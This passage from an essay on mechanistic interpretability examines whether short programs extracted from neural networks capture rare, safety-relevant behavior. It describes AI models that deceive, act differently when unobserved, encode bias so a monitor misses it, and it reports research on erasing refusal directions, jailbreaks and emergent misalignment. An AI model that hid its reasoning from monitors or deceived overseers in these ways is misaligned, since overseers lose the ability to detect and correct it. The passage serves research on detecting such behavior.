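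The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. If a neuron's activity rises and falls with a period of ten, Nikankin and colleagues' procedure could label it a detector of the last digit. The disagreement is about whether the neurons form one method or contribute separate clues. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the two input numbers into their sum, and they accept that the models may use the clock method alongside others.

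Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as a single token. In one example, they ran 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. The model answered 573, with the units digit from the second sum and the other digits from the first.

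In Llama 3 8B, swapping one group during addition changed the answer exactly as intended in only 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the 70B version, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups are also large, covering on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer of the smaller model. The main tests used only sums without carrying. Carrying makes the digits depend on each other, so sums with carrying are a harder test of a digit-by-digit program.

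A program for arithmetic should work however a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare arithmetic expressions, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. The formats share a core of important neurons. Llama-3-8B sometimes solved a problem in code or words but failed on the bare expression. In these cases, copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

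Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit in different states. The result is strong evidence for a shared final stage, but the copied neurons may only carry an answer already computed in the successful run. The neurons' labels also vary more across formats than the set of neurons does. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although the overlap between label sets was much higher, so most neurons kept some of their labels. A program written from the labels for bare sums would therefore need changes before it described how the model does arithmetic that appears in code.

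A faithful program would also have to reproduce how the model's accuracy varies with the format of the problem. Llama-3-8B got 75.4% of multiplications right as bare arithmetic, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems. A program that always multiplied correctly would be unfaithful in all three formats because it would not reproduce the model's errors.

Arithmetic in these models thus falls somewhere between a clean algorithm and an arbitrary collection of rules. A short description can capture some of its regularities, especially for addition, but turning that description into a working program has so far been a long process that loses information.

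### Replacing an attention head with a rule

Researchers have also tried to explain single attention heads on ordinary text, where the tail should be easier to see than in arithmetic. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Dursley" has appeared as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then at the next "urs" the head attends to the "ley" that followed the earlier "urs" and predicts "ley" again.

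In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate, participants discussed replacing an induction head with a few lines of Python that implement exactly this rule. They guessed that the code would recover 10–20% of the loss increase caused by replacing the head's output with its average. None of them had run that exact test, but one thought the range fitted Redwood Research's causal scrubbing results.

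Those results came from a two-layer model with two induction heads. Researchers scored only predictions at tokens where induction tends to help. They extended the textbook account in stages, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes:

| What the explanation lets the induction heads use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The current token, plus one earlier head that reports the previous token | 35% |
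| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens when deciding where to look | 76% |
| Also the full output of the heads that track the previous token and copies of the current one | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but treating heads that look for copies of the current token as if they looked only at the current token | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last explanation to the one that scored 91% because it is more specific. The rows look more like a slope than a sharp bend, and each gain came from something the textbook rule ignores, such as matching several tokens in a row. A program can also be a poor match even when each of its parts seems adequate. When the parts of the textbook account were tested separately, restricting what the heads copy recovered 90%, restricting the keys recovered 79%, and restricting the queries recovered 51%, but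 applying all three restrictions at once recovered only 35%.

The other much-debated figure concerned an attention head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that this head mostly stops the model from repeating itself. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

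To test the explanation, they removed everything the head does that the explanation doesn't cover. At each position, the head could respond only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly as the next token, and could only lower their scores. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect, measured by KL divergence, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

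This figure depends heavily on how the effect is measured and how strict the explanation is. The explanation recovered 82% as measured by the average change in loss, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. When McDougall and colleagues counted the size of each change regardless of direction, it recovered 45%.

A stricter account of where the head looks, using only how strongly the model was already predicting each earlier token, recovered 25%. Allowing for closely related words and fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the improvement required about 100,000 fitted numbers. Participants in the debate quoted 30–40% for a stricter explanation of this head, a range between the two published results.

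The unexplained behavior need not come from a different skill. In 57 of 6,000 cases, the adjusted version still differed substantially from the real model. In 39 of those, the head attended mainly to a capitalized word, and McDougall and colleagues suspect that it was still suppressing copies, in cases their formula did not cover. The head would then be an algorithm with exceptions, doing one recognizable job under conditions that take many details to describe.

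These figures are from 2022 and 2023 and cover small models. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% figure for fitted neurons in GPT-J is newer, but it measures accuracy on sums rather than effects on ordinary text, so we can't use it to tell whether explanations have improved. One participant in the debate expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, and therefore thought explaining 99% of a model would be extraordinarily hard.

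### Where a long tail would come from

There are two well-known reasons to expect a network to have a long tail of heuristics and special cases that each affect few inputs but together account for much of its behavior.

The first concerns skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns separate skills, roughly in order of how often they are useful. If the skills are ranked by use, the model assumes that skill number k accounts for a share of uses proportional to

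k^−(1+α),

where α is a positive number. After the network has learned the n most useful skills, the share still missing is roughly proportional to n^−α. A large network therefore improves smoothly even though it gains each skill separately.

The same formula gives a frontier if a program includes the most-used skills first and each one takes about the same amount of code. With an unlimited supply of skills, the coverage would be:

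| Skills included | Uses covered if α = 1 | Uses covered if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 9% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% | 76% |

When α is 1, the frontier has a sharp bend. When α is 0.1, halving what is missing takes about 1,000 times as many skills. Language models' loss falls slowly as they grow, which corresponds to a small α in this theory. So the three pictures may differ in degree, depending on how unequally a network uses its skills.

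Michaud, Liu and colleagues showed the effect in a toy problem built from many subtasks with unequal frequencies. The evidence for language models is less direct, since nobody has a full list of a model's skills or knows whether the skills are separate. Skills could also share code, which would make the program shorter than the table implies. Nanda's view that GPT-4 beats GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places would fit this theory.

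Simple statistics may account for part of the common end of the curve. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with heuristics such as word frequency, which words usually follow the last four, and which words are related in meaning to the context. The correlation with each heuristic changes differently during training. A correlation doesn't show that a model contains the heuristic, because any good predictor of text will agree with word frequencies to some extent.

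The second reason is memorization. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner may need to memorize rare examples in order to do well on new ones. Suppose a kind of input makes up a share q of all data. The chance that it appears exactly once among n training examples is

nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is highest when q = 1/n. A training set can't show whether a one-off example is a fluke or belongs to a rare kind that will come up again. But if the data contain a great many rare kinds, ignoring all the one-offs is costly. For example, suppose a million training examples include 200,000 kinds that appear once each, and each kind really does make up about one in a million inputs. Together, they account for about 20% of future inputs.

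A rare skill is still a rule, so an extracted program can cover every input that needs it with one piece of code, but the program has to store a memorized example if no rule produces it. Better extraction methods could therefore shorten the part of the tail made of skills, but not the part made of arbitrary facts.

### What pruned networks forget

If networks have long tails, then simplifying them should damage rare cases first. Engineers have long simplified networks by pruning, which sets many weights to zero to save memory and computing time. Image classifiers can lose most of their weights this way with little change in overall accuracy.

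In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared groups of networks trained with and without pruning. The two groups had similar overall accuracy but usually gave different answers on a small set of images. Pruning disproportionately harmed performance on rare kinds of data, and the affected images tended to be unusual or noisy, and harder for people to classify too.

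Both findings can hold because rare classes have little effect on overall accuracy. If a class makes up 1% of images and pruning cuts accuracy on it from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, and a small improvement on common classes could offset that drop. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, because a network that no longer reproduces a mislabeled training image has lost fidelity without becoming less useful.

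Language models show a similar split between general methods and stored details. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared two abilities as they pruned models or used smaller ones. Shrinking models by more than about 30% markedly worsened their recall of facts from training, but their ability to use information given in the prompt largely survived reductions of 60–70%. A short rule can describe induction, which is one simple way of using the prompt, whereas facts have to be stored one by one.

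Pruning is only indirect evidence about extracted programs. A pruned network still has too many weights to read, and engineers often train it further, which can change its behavior in other ways. Pruning methods also typically remove weights that are small or have little effect on average loss, while extraction removes whatever is awkward to write in the chosen language. An extracted program can keep a rare exception that fits on one line but lose a common behavior that depends on thousands of weak signals. Lal and Mithal's shortened rule lists are more direct evidence, and two of them were much less faithful on the inputs that the network got wrong.

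## The argument that safety-relevant behavior falls in what a short program omits

Pruning a network tends to damage its performance on rare cases first, and shortening an extracted program can do the same. How much this matters for safety depends on what those cases are. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that risks often arise in these rare cases. They hold that much of a large model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule gets right, so compressing the model into something readable loses these edge cases.

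Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A short program keeps a network's common behavior and drops its rare behavior.
2. Serious failures are mostly rare.
3. Nothing in the extraction favors keeping the harmful cases.
4. So a program's high average fidelity is weak evidence that the network is safe.

If a network behaves harmfully on a fraction q of inputs, a program that omits this behavior loses at most q in fidelity. If q is one in a million, the omission lowers fidelity from 100% to 99.9999% at worst. An investigator who accepts any program above 90%, as Huang and colleagues did, would not notice the omission.

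Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an advanced model is too large to explain briefly. Its weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, or one paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. But a network with many weights can do something simple. Huang and colleagues' three-line program for finding the most frequent character came from a network with about three million weights. The size argument is stronger for language models, which store many separate facts. Even for these, an extracted program could be between a kilobyte and a terabyte in size. Nobody can memorize ten megabytes of source code, but engineers maintain programs of that size by reading the parts they need.

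### Rare behavior and complex behavior

Some extraction methods drop rare behavior by design. TREPAN gives low priority to disagreements with the network that affect few inputs, and Lal and Mithal deleted every rule that no training example had used.

Newer work on pruned networks fits this pattern. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tests four pruning methods on image classifiers for two medical datasets in which some conditions are rare. As pruning removed up to 95% of the weights, performance generally fell earlier and further on the rarer conditions than on the common ones, though moderate pruning still gave a practical balance between size and performance. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* also shows that pruned networks are more sensitive to corrupted images, so the damage extends to inputs outside the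 training distribution.

But a length limit doesn't exclude behavior just for being rare. It excludes whatever adds little fidelity for its length:

gain per line = share of inputs affected ÷ extra lines needed.

Suppose one behavior affects 1% of inputs and needs 10,000 lines, while another affects one input in 10,000 and needs a single line. The rarer behavior adds 100 times as much fidelity per line, so a good extraction method would include it first. Rarity and complexity are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

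| | Few lines | Many lines |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Repeating a name from earlier in the text | Recalling facts about the world |
| Rare | Misbehaving when a password appears | Misreading unusual medical images |

A short program will probably include the copying rule and leave out most of the facts and the misread images. It will include the password rule only if someone finds it. If the password appears in one input in a billion, an investigator who samples a million inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. The program has room for the rule, but an investigator who hasn't seen the password has no reason to add it. A longer program would help with the misread images but not with the password, which requires a better search.

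The formula counts extra lines because a behavior can reuse code that the program already contains. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt suggests training a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then testing whether researchers can discover this from its internals. The condition would be very long if written from scratch, because recognizing incorrect code takes a lot of knowledge. But a model that is good at programming already has that knowledge, and adding the sad tone takes only one more line in a program that includes it.

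The claim that short programs drop rare behavior is roughly right when that behavior is also complicated. If the rare behavior follows a simple rule, the claim holds only when the investigator relies on ordinary samples.

### Which serious failures are rare

Many harmful behaviors are common. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which may reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. The paper notes that developers can readily measure sycophancy from a model's answers and then change its training. They therefore don't need an extracted program to find it. The claim that serious failures are mostly rare is more plausible if limited to failures that survive ordinary testing, since developers have a chance to notice and fix the frequent ones.

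Even the narrower claim has exceptions. Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. The training data rewarded favoring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries in more critical language. This affects a large share of applications, though a single summary may look unremarkable. The rule "use harsher wording for these nationalities" is simple and applies often, so an extraction method that compared the wording of summaries might find it early and include it in a short program.

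How rare a failure appears also depends on which situations people test. Smith and colleagues warn that a model might act helpfully during testing and harm its users after deployment. The harmful behavior would never appear in the tests but might be common afterwards.

People also use "safety-relevant" for at least three different things:

- **Planted triggers.** Someone trains a network to misbehave when a particular phrase or pattern appears, which is a backdoor. The rule can be very short.
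- **Blunders on unusual inputs.** A network misreads a rare disease or an odd traffic scene because its heuristics don't cover the case or conflict with each other. Nobody intended the error, and describing it may take many lines.
- **Sustained goal-directed deception.** A network misleads people in order to achieve something, and adapts what it does to what they believe.

Smith and colleagues use a scheme from animal research to distinguish triggers from strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays, might be trying to change its owner's beliefs, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly skeptical, a learned habit is the more likely explanation. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if the opponent's beliefs were different. Smith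 and colleagues group a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice with the dog, because the model is probably just carrying out a trained response.

The numbered argument and Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases both apply best to blunders, which tend to be rare and complicated. The point about edge cases is weaker for triggers, which are missing from a program because nobody has found them, not because they would make it too long. Deception is harder to classify because it may depend on abilities the network also uses for ordinary work.

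### Whether extraction can favor the dangerous cases

Investigators could give harmful cases more weight. VIPER already does this for moves that hurt the score in a game, but only because games have scores. A language model would need a comparable number for the harm done by any answer in any conversation. The weighting also affects only situations in the collected data, so it can't help with a trigger that never appears there.

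Greenblatt considers another approach, which is to explain more than 98% of the safety-relevant components and ignore the rest, but worries that nobody could understand those components so thoroughly without understanding many others. Investigators would also have to know beforehand which components matter for safety, and that is much of what they want to find out.

A more modest hope is to rule out bad behavior without understanding most of the model. Greenblatt cited a precedent from 2023, when reading a model's written reasoning was enough to rule out a good deal of problematic thinking. But Greenblatt saw no particular reason to assume that the unexplained part of a network's internals contains nothing interesting, and wanted researchers to test the idea directly.

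A person who turns a network into readable rules may also miss exceptions that the software would have kept. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that explaining things leads learners to search for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions. The claim that nothing favors harmful cases fairly describes most current methods, but investigators can make it less true where they know what harm looks like and can collect examples.

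### The 98% argument

The 2023 debate between Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and their moderator, Habryka, includes a version of this argument specific to language models. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than roughly 98% does no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might cover only abilities that weaker models already had and that presented no safety concern. Anything dangerous about GPT-4 could be in the unexplained part. The same reasoning applies to any model and its predecessor.

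A numerical example shows what the percentage can and can't establish. Suppose the zero point, simple word statistics, gives a loss of 7.0, the older model 2.1 and the newer model 2.0. An explanation of the newer model with a loss of 2.1 then scores

(7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 98%.

An explanation could get this score by being slightly worse than the newer model on every token, or by matching it exactly on 99% of tokens and adding 10 to the loss on each of the others. In the second case, it might contain nearly all of the newer model's special abilities, or it might lack exactly those. Greenblatt accepts that an explanation with a lower score could include some of what is new in GPT-4. The objection is that the score doesn't show whether it does.

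Nanda called this a compelling point. Nanda supported the reply that GPT-4's advantage lies in a few crucial places by recalling work on scaling by Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in which larger models reached almost no loss on more tokens instead of improving a little on every token. That evidence came from models much smaller than GPT-4.

Nanda's reply weakens the case for a universal 98% threshold, but a 99% explanation could still miss crucial places that an 80% explanation includes, so investigators would have to test those places separately. Greenblatt suggested testing explanations on a set of programming problems of which GPT-4 solved about 50% and GPT-3.5 about 20%. An explanation that solved 40% would cover two-thirds of the gap. Shlegeris proposed adding an explanation taken from a large model to a small one and checking whether this closed 80% of the gap between them on a task where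 the large model is vastly better. Greenblatt thought this would be far harder than anything the field had done.

Nanda also listed several ways that ablation, rather than a gap in the explanation, could cause some of the missing performance. Replacing a signal with its average can disrupt the layer normalization that follows. Replacing it with a signal from another input can introduce irrelevant information. Two attention heads may partly cancel each other, so changing one leaves the other's effect unopposed. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might be wrong.

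Geng and colleagues' later results on circuits support Nanda's point that the ablation itself can matter. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. If performance recovered, the ablation might have caused the drop, although the retrained parts might also have learned to do what the explanation left out. Ablation can't explain poor performance in an extracted program that runs on its own, because there is no surrounding network to disrupt.

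A label that looks right can still omit important parts of what a neuron does. For example, Greenblatt pointed out that if a model has many neurons that respond to French text, they can't all be doing the same job. Much of a neuron's usefulness may lie in how its behavior differs from the label "this text is French". A program built from such labels would capture only what the neurons have in common.

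In a comment on the debate, the researcher Rohin Shah wrote that existing methods could reach 99% only by including a large part of the model, which defeats the purpose of a simple explanation. Shah guessed that the models really are that messy, while another commenter, John Wentworth, blamed primitive methods. Shah also doubted that every useful application needs 99%. Both Nanda and Shah were pessimistic about the ambitious goal of listing every feature in a model and confirming that none is deceptive, which Nanda thought would need something like 99.9%.

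### Whether deception needs machinery that a short program would include

By 2025, Nanda had also come to doubt that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) describes models as a mixture of clean structure and a "massive, messy" long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behavior. Nanda gives this tail as one of several reasons not to rely on interpretability alone. But Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, though he isn't sure.

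One reason to think so is that strategic deception is hard. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, list the capabilities it probably requires. A model needs some picture of the world, an idea of what it is and whether it is being tested, and a way to predict what people believe and how they will react. It also has to pursue a goal over a long period and, if people monitor its written reasoning, keep its plans out of that reasoning.

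Most of these abilities are useful for honest work too. A model that explains tax law has to estimate what the reader already knows, and one that manages a software project has to pursue a goal for hours. A program that reproduced this ordinary behavior faithfully would need code for predicting readers' reactions and for planning. Deception could reuse that code, just as the sad tone reuses knowledge of programming. On this view, a short program couldn't leave out the code that deception relies on without becoming much less faithful to the model's ordinary behavior.

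That supports Nanda's guess about capabilities, but the program still might not reveal whether the network deceives anyone. Suppose an honest model and a deceptive one both contain a function that predicts how a reader will react to a draft. The honest model uses it to choose the clearest draft. The deceptive model does the same unless it concludes that nobody is checking, and then it chooses the most misleading draft. The two programs might differ by a single line. A slightly shortened version of the deceptive program could omit that line, and an investigator who read it would find the ability to predict readers, which any good assistant needs, but no sign that the model uses it to mislead them.

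The missing line could easily be lost even if the network runs the check on every input, because the result never changes the output while the network is being tested. A method that simplifies a program while preserving its tested outputs can delete the check, much as a compiler deletes code that has no effect. Huang and colleagues' pruning could also remove connections like these, because it selects connections by their effect on the network's predictions for the data it uses. An investigator is more likely to find the check by reading the full internals than by reading the simplified program.

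Deception may not have a tidy mechanism. In the 2023 debate, Nanda expected it to split into many smaller, subtler features that blend into general social reasoning. The later guess that deception is in the clean part could still hold if those smaller features are themselves regular, but the split would make deception harder to recognize.

Smith and colleagues give two thought experiments in which deceptive answers have no common cause. In the first, the model is only a huge table of stored replies. Some replies might be deceptive, but nothing in the table would mark them as such. They note that a table covering every possible conversation would need more storage than the universe could supply, so a real model could work this way only in part.

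Their more realistic example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. The program needs no rule about discovered attacks, because it finds each one through a fresh search. Similarly, a model that searched for the best way to reach a goal might mislead people whenever doing so helped, without containing any component for deception.

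The chess example is a problem for the numbered argument as well as for Nanda's guess. A basic chess search is a short program, and a faithful copy would omit nothing. A reader could understand every line and still not foresee the tactics the program would produce. The danger in such a case comes from what the program does when it runs, and making the copy more faithful wouldn't reveal it.

Greenblatt raises a similar concern about long programs. Even if a huge program explained 100% of a model in variables that people understand, its parts might interact in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming. In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one commenter suggests replacing a model with the 99.9% of it that people understand, which would leave out whatever is hidden in the last 0.1%. Another replies that a long tail of heuristics that each make sense may still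 do something unexpected together.

Angelou and Smith leave open the possibility that most of a model is interpretable but strategic deception falls in the small part that isn't. Nobody has evidence that settles this. The argument from reusable machinery makes it unlikely that all the machinery for deception is hidden in a tail of rare heuristics, but the decision to use that machinery could be hidden there.

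### How much a harmless-looking program should reassure

Shlegeris suggested asking how strongly an explanation favors the conclusion that a model is safe, as a function of how much it explains, without expecting a single threshold. Suppose an investigator reads an extracted program and finds nothing harmful. Let s be the chance that the program would include the harmful behavior if the network had it, and assume that the investigator would recognize it and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing is then

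1 / (1 − s)

times as likely if the network is safe as if it is harmful. For an investigator who started with a 10% suspicion, the results are:

| Chance that the program would include the behavior (s) | Strength of the evidence for safety | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 0.1% |

Fidelity doesn't appear in the formula, and s can be much higher or lower than fidelity. A program fitted to ordinary samples might match a network on 99.99% of inputs and have almost no chance of including a one-in-a-billion password, while a program with 80% fidelity might be very likely to include the biased wording in the loan summaries. So the numbered argument is right that high average fidelity is weak evidence of safety on its own, but the reason is that s depends on the kind of harm and on how the investigator looked for it. Greenblatt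 doubted that interpretability would ever provide evidence against scheming stronger than a factor of 10, even if the field went well. In this simplified model, that limit corresponds to an s of no more than 90%.

A low-fidelity program can still help find evidence of danger. If a program that matches only half of a network's behavior contains a suspicious rule, an investigator can run the network on an input that should trigger the rule and check whether the network follows it. Greenblatt expected finding such evidence to be much easier than showing that a model has no dangerous behavior.

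To estimate s for a given method, researchers need networks with known harmful behavior. Shlegeris saw a dilemma in building them. If the builders may use only simple training methods, the behavior may be much easier to detect than deception that arises on its own. If they may use any method, they can design the network to defeat the tools under test, including tools that would have caught a real case.

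## Where harmful behaviors have been found inside networks

Several research teams have searched language models for the source of a particular safety-related behavior. Some behaviors depended on a very small part of the network, which is evidence against the view that a long tail of heuristics produces them. Others left almost no signs that an investigator could interpret.

### Refusal and a single direction

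A transformer's internal state is the list of numbers it keeps for each position, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. As a candidate, they took the difference between each model's average internal state on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones.

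Erasing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous. These results held in all 13 open chat models tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

This structure is much simpler than a bag of heuristics. But developers deliberately train refusal as a safeguard, and it is common in response to harmful requests, so one would expect a short program to include it anyway.

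The program would also have to predict which requests the model refuses. Let h(x) be the internal state on request x, and let r be the refusal direction. A one-line rule might be

refuse if r · h(x) > t,

where r · h(x) measures how far the state lies along the direction and t is a threshold. The rule is short only because h(x) contains the work of all the earlier layers. To run without the network, a program would need its own rules for getting from the words of a request to that number, and those could be very long. Arditi and colleagues' experiments set the number artificially, so they show what follows from it and leave open how the model arrives at it.

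A model's default instructions can also change the effect of removing the refusal direction. On a second set of harmful requests, removing it from Llama-2 70B bypassed refusal 62.9% of the time without the default instructions, but only 4.4% of the time with them. For Qwen 72B, the instructions made almost no difference. A program that represents refusal as a single switch would therefore describe Qwen fairly well but Llama-2 badly.

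Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. The directions differed, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

They then steered three models on 200 prompts, half of which the models should have refused and half of which they should have answered. Without steering, each model was right exactly 50% of the time. With strong steering, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in every model, because the models refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. Gemma 2 9B, steered along the main safety direction, refused all 200. The lack of improvement in accuracy is expected, because steering adds the same amount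 to every prompt's score and so can't help a model tell prompts apart. But the Gemma result shows that someone can control a behavior this completely without knowing when it would normally occur.

Erasing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama 3 and 81% in Gemma 2. Erasing the best direction from any one kind removed 74%, 39% and 14%, respectively. Joad and colleagues also examined the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in these models. A small set was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was specific to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Refusal therefore resembles the behavior of the networks that follow one compact method with many exceptions.

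*Minionese* (2026) summarizes experiments that split refusal into stages, with one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal in place. A faithful program would therefore need separate variables for harmfulness and refusal.

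### Detecting a behavior and controlling it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested researchers' common assumption that a direction which reveals a behavior will also control it. The behavior they studied was making up answers. They asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, about 50 things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 that do. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier reading the model's internal state separated the two groups perfectly. The model still made up answers to about 70% of questions in a larger set about things that don't exist.

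Adding the difference between the two groups' average states made the model fabricate more. A second detecting direction, built from words that typically open cautious or confident answers, reduced fabrication only to about 40%. This second direction was about 83 degrees from the direction that produces refusals, and the refusal direction was a weak detector of invented names.

Output format was a counterexample. The same model normally wraps computer-readable data in unwanted formatting marks. One direction distinguished wrapped from clean output, and adding that same direction removed the marks every time. Galeone and colleagues found no way to predict from the angle between two directions which behaviors would be steerable, so an investigator has to test detection and control separately.

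*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that features that detect a behavior in a finished answer are poor at predicting it beforehand. This is a problem for an extracted program, which starts from the input and so has to predict the behavior.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for its source.

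They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after the extra training. They selected 1,000 of the features whose activity had risen most and steered the model with each. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. Among the models they examined, the change in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the aligned ones.

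The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad and misalignment test scores were still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The structure behind misaligned behavior may exist before a model is trained on bad advice. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in internal state gave a small set of directions, and those from four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily. Blocking these directions throughout training on narrow bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.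 Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the block also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment did not separate the spread of misalignment from learning the advice.

Very small changes to the weights can be enough. Wang and colleagues describe a separate 2025 study that induced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two lists of numbers, a and b:

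W′ = W + b aᵀ.

For a square matrix with 5,120 rows, the two lists contain 10,240 numbers in total, while the matrix contains about 26 million. The resulting behavior may still be much harder to describe than the change itself, because any advice on robbing a bank also draws on what the model had learned before the change.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a possible reason why small changes spread so widely. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, low-rank adapters caused broad misalignment. Higher-rank adapters, which have more adjustable numbers, taught the model to write insecure code more precisely and caused less broad misalignment. Perhaps a very small adapter has too few adjustable numbers to encode the narrow skill, so training activates an existing persona that happens to produce bad code. Two smaller models did not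 show this pattern, and their misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for individual weights instead of directions. They estimated how much the loss on a harmful answer would change if they set a weight w to zero:

change in loss ≈ −w × (∂loss/∂w).

Researchers removed the weights that contributed most to harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 in a 14-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. Removing weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, though they became more likely to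 refuse ordinary questions about finance.

A different set of weights mattered for emergent misalignment. When Orgad and colleagues removed these weights before the training that causes it, the models still learned the narrow behavior but became less broadly misaligned. In most cases, removing weights found using training data on one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

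These results show that the weights are necessary for harmful behavior, but not that they form a small program for it. Orgad and colleagues point out that keeping only those weights and zeroing the rest makes the model collapse. Further training on harmful examples also largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge had remained.

### Which answers turn out misaligned

A model with emergent misalignment still gives mostly acceptable answers. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a broader set of 48. A program that reproduced this behavior would have to predict which answers would be misaligned. This is much harder than distinguishing one model from another, which is what the toxic persona feature does.

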